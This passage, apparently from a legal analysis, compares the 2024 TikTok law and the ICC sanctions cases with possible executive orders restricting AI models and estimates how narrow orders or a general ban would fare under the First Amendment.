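### How the 2024 TikTok law avoided the exception

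Congress got around IEEPA's exception by passing a separate law, the Protecting Americans from Foreign Adversary Controlled Applications Act, which Joe Biden signed on 24 April 2024. It barred app stores and hosting companies from carrying TikTok unless ByteDance sold it within 270 days. The president could extend the deadline once, by up to 90 days, and could apply the law to other large apps under the control of China, Russia, Iran or North Korea. The bans closely resembled those of 2020.

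The Supreme Court upheld the law in *TikTok v. Garland* on 17 January 2025, two days before the ban was due to start. No justice dissented, although the ban would affect TikTok's roughly 170 million American users. In an unsigned opinion, the Court assumed without deciding that the law restricted speech. It treated the law as content-neutral because Congress's aim of stopping China from collecting Americans' data did not depend on what users said in their videos. The law passed intermediate scrutiny because that interest was important and a sale would let TikTok continue. Trump then postponed enforcement for about a year while he arranged a sale.

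The concern about data helped the government under the First Amendment because it had nothing to do with anyone's message. In 2020 the same concern had hurt its case by helping to bring the bans within IEEPA's exception. The justices upheld the law without relying on the government's other concern, that China might secretly change what users saw. Justice Neil Gorsuch agreed with the result but doubted that the law was content-neutral. The court stressed that its decision was narrow.

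An AI order would share some of the features that helped the TikTok law, depending on the model.

| Feature of the TikTok law | American company's model | Chinese open weights | Chinese company's hosted chatbot |
|---|---|---|---|
| A hostile state can control the supplier | No | Yes, but not copies that Americans run | Yes |
| The supplier collects Americans' data | Yes, but not for a hostile state | No, if users run the model themselves | Yes |
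| A sale would end the ban | No, though fixing a fault might | Of little use once copies circulate | Yes |
| The reason is unrelated to content | Depends on the danger | Yes for sabotage, no for propaganda | Yes for data, no for propaganda |

Only the Chinese chatbot closely resembles the TikTok case. Even there, an executive order would lack a decision by Congress itself, which passed the TikTok law after hearings and classified briefings. Congress could pass a statute against American models, but they would have no foreign owner, and the court's reasoning about TikTok depended heavily on foreign ownership.

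### Sanctions over the International Criminal Court

The International Criminal Court (ICC) tries people for war crimes and other atrocities. In February 2025 Trump used IEEPA to sanction its prosecutor, Karim Khan, after the court issued arrest warrants for Israeli leaders. The order barred anyone from providing "services" for Khan's benefit, and Americans who had advised his office stopped for fear of prosecution. Matthew Smith, who runs a human-rights group, stopped giving the office evidence of atrocities against the Rohingya people of Myanmar. Gabor Rona, a law professor, abandoned plans for legal briefs and articles.

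In *Smith v. Trump* (2025), Judge Nancy Torresen of the U.S. District Court for the District of Maine suspended the order as it applied to Smith and a fellow advocate, holding that it probably failed even intermediate scrutiny. The government wanted to protect American and allied personnel from prosecution, but the order also banned help with cases in Myanmar and Afghanistan, and the government did not explain how that help undermined that aim. Torresen did not rule on the informational-materials exception because there was little evidence yet that officials would enforce the order against information.

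Twelve days later Furman (2025), in *Rona v. Trump*, went further and permanently barred the government from enforcing the order against Rona and another professor. He applied strict scrutiny because the order banned their speech only if it benefited Khan. The government argued that broad sanctions create leverage over the prosecutor. Furman replied that this argument would put no limit on the president's power to punish speech to discourage something else. In 2021 another judge in New York had suspended a 2020 order with the same wording, and the government had not appealed. So a developer that wins in a trial court could face a nearly identical order from a later administration or the same president in a later term.

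The professors dropped their claim under the exception after OFAC added the exception to its rules for these sanctions. The government still argued that the exception covers only standardized materials, not "interactive and dynamic" training, and that the order might forbid a legal brief written at Khan's request. Furman used these arguments against the government because they showed that the order restricted speech that the exception did not protect.

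The government could have the same problem if it argued that a chatbot's answers fall outside the exception because they are made to order. The professors in the ICC cases wanted to provide tailored expert advice, so describing a model as a consultant would make the order look more like a restriction on that kind of speech. The comparison is imperfect because the consultants in those cases were people, and a judge who agreed with Salib would reject it.

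The government has kept losing these cases at the trial level. On 28 September 2026, the Maine court let Smith's central claims proceed, according to the ACLU's *Court Denies Trump Administration's Bid to Dismiss Case Challenging ICC Sanctions* (2026). On 9 October the administration sanctioned the ICC itself. Four days later, Furman temporarily protected two American advocacy groups but refused to strike down the 2025 order as a whole, according to The Jerusalem Post's *US judge bars sanctions on human rights orgs for working with ICC*. The two groups won a further ruling on 23 November. DAWN's *Judge Blocks Trump From Punishing Americans Advocating for Justice at the ICC* (2026), a statement by one of the groups, says the ruling bars the government from punishing Americans for sharing evidence with the ICC or working with a sanctioned UN expert and Palestinian rights groups. Common Dreams'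 *'Landmark' Ruling Bars Trump From Punishing Americans Who Work With ICC* (2026) reports that the ruling rests on the First Amendment, and Akram-Boshar's *Federal Judge Permanently Bars Trump From Penalizing Groups Working With the ICC* (2026) describes the bar as permanent.

Three ICC judges sued in June 2026, claiming in *Prost v. Trump* that the sanctions exceed IEEPA, deny due process and violate the Administrative Procedure Act. The summary of their claims does not mention free speech, probably because the Supreme Court held in 2020 that foreign organizations abroad have no First Amendment rights. A Chinese developer in release D would have the same difficulty, but its American users could sue instead, as WeChat's users did successfully in 2020.

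### A narrow order compared with a general ban

Suppose evaluators find that a hosted American model can break into power companies' networks with little human help. A narrow order might last 60 days and require the developer to switch off the model's ability to operate other computers. The government would give the developer the evidence, lift the order early if the developer fixed the problem, and have to justify any extension in court. A general ban would stop anyone from releasing a model above some threshold of computing power until officials were satisfied that it was safe.

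The narrow order would probably survive. It restricts the model's actions but not its written answers, so a court could follow *Corley* and apply intermediate scrutiny. The test results would address Torresen's complaint about missing evidence, and the deadline and court review would meet most of *Freedman*'s requirements. An equally short order against explaining how to attack a power network would be more likely to be struck down, because it would be content-based. The government could still cite *Holder*, which involved the one law that the Supreme Court counted as passing strict scrutiny. The Court upheld that law because Congress had made specific findings and an official had explained in a sworn statement why even peaceful training helped terrorists.

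The general ban's one advantage is that a computing threshold does not depend on the content of a model's outputs. But the ban would hold back harmless models along with dangerous ones, and the standard "satisfied that it was safe" gives officials almost as much discretion as the encryption rules did. Mark and Scher, who favour regulation, warn that an outright moratorium could come close to a classic prior restraint if the First Amendment protects AI. The ban would be most likely to survive if a judge held that neither weights nor outputs are speech.

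A narrow order is harder to write for open weights, because users can remove safeguards after they download the file. The narrowest effective order might delay release of the whole file for a fixed period while allowing hosted access, which would leave the public another way to use the model.

As a rough estimate, assuming a statute authorizes each order, the 60-day limit on computer use might have a 75% chance of surviving a First Amendment challenge. A temporary hold on one model's weights might have a 50% chance, and a general ban perhaps 15%. The first two estimates depend on the government showing its evidence to the developer, because a court could hardly review an order as unexplained as Anthropic says the June 2026 letter was.
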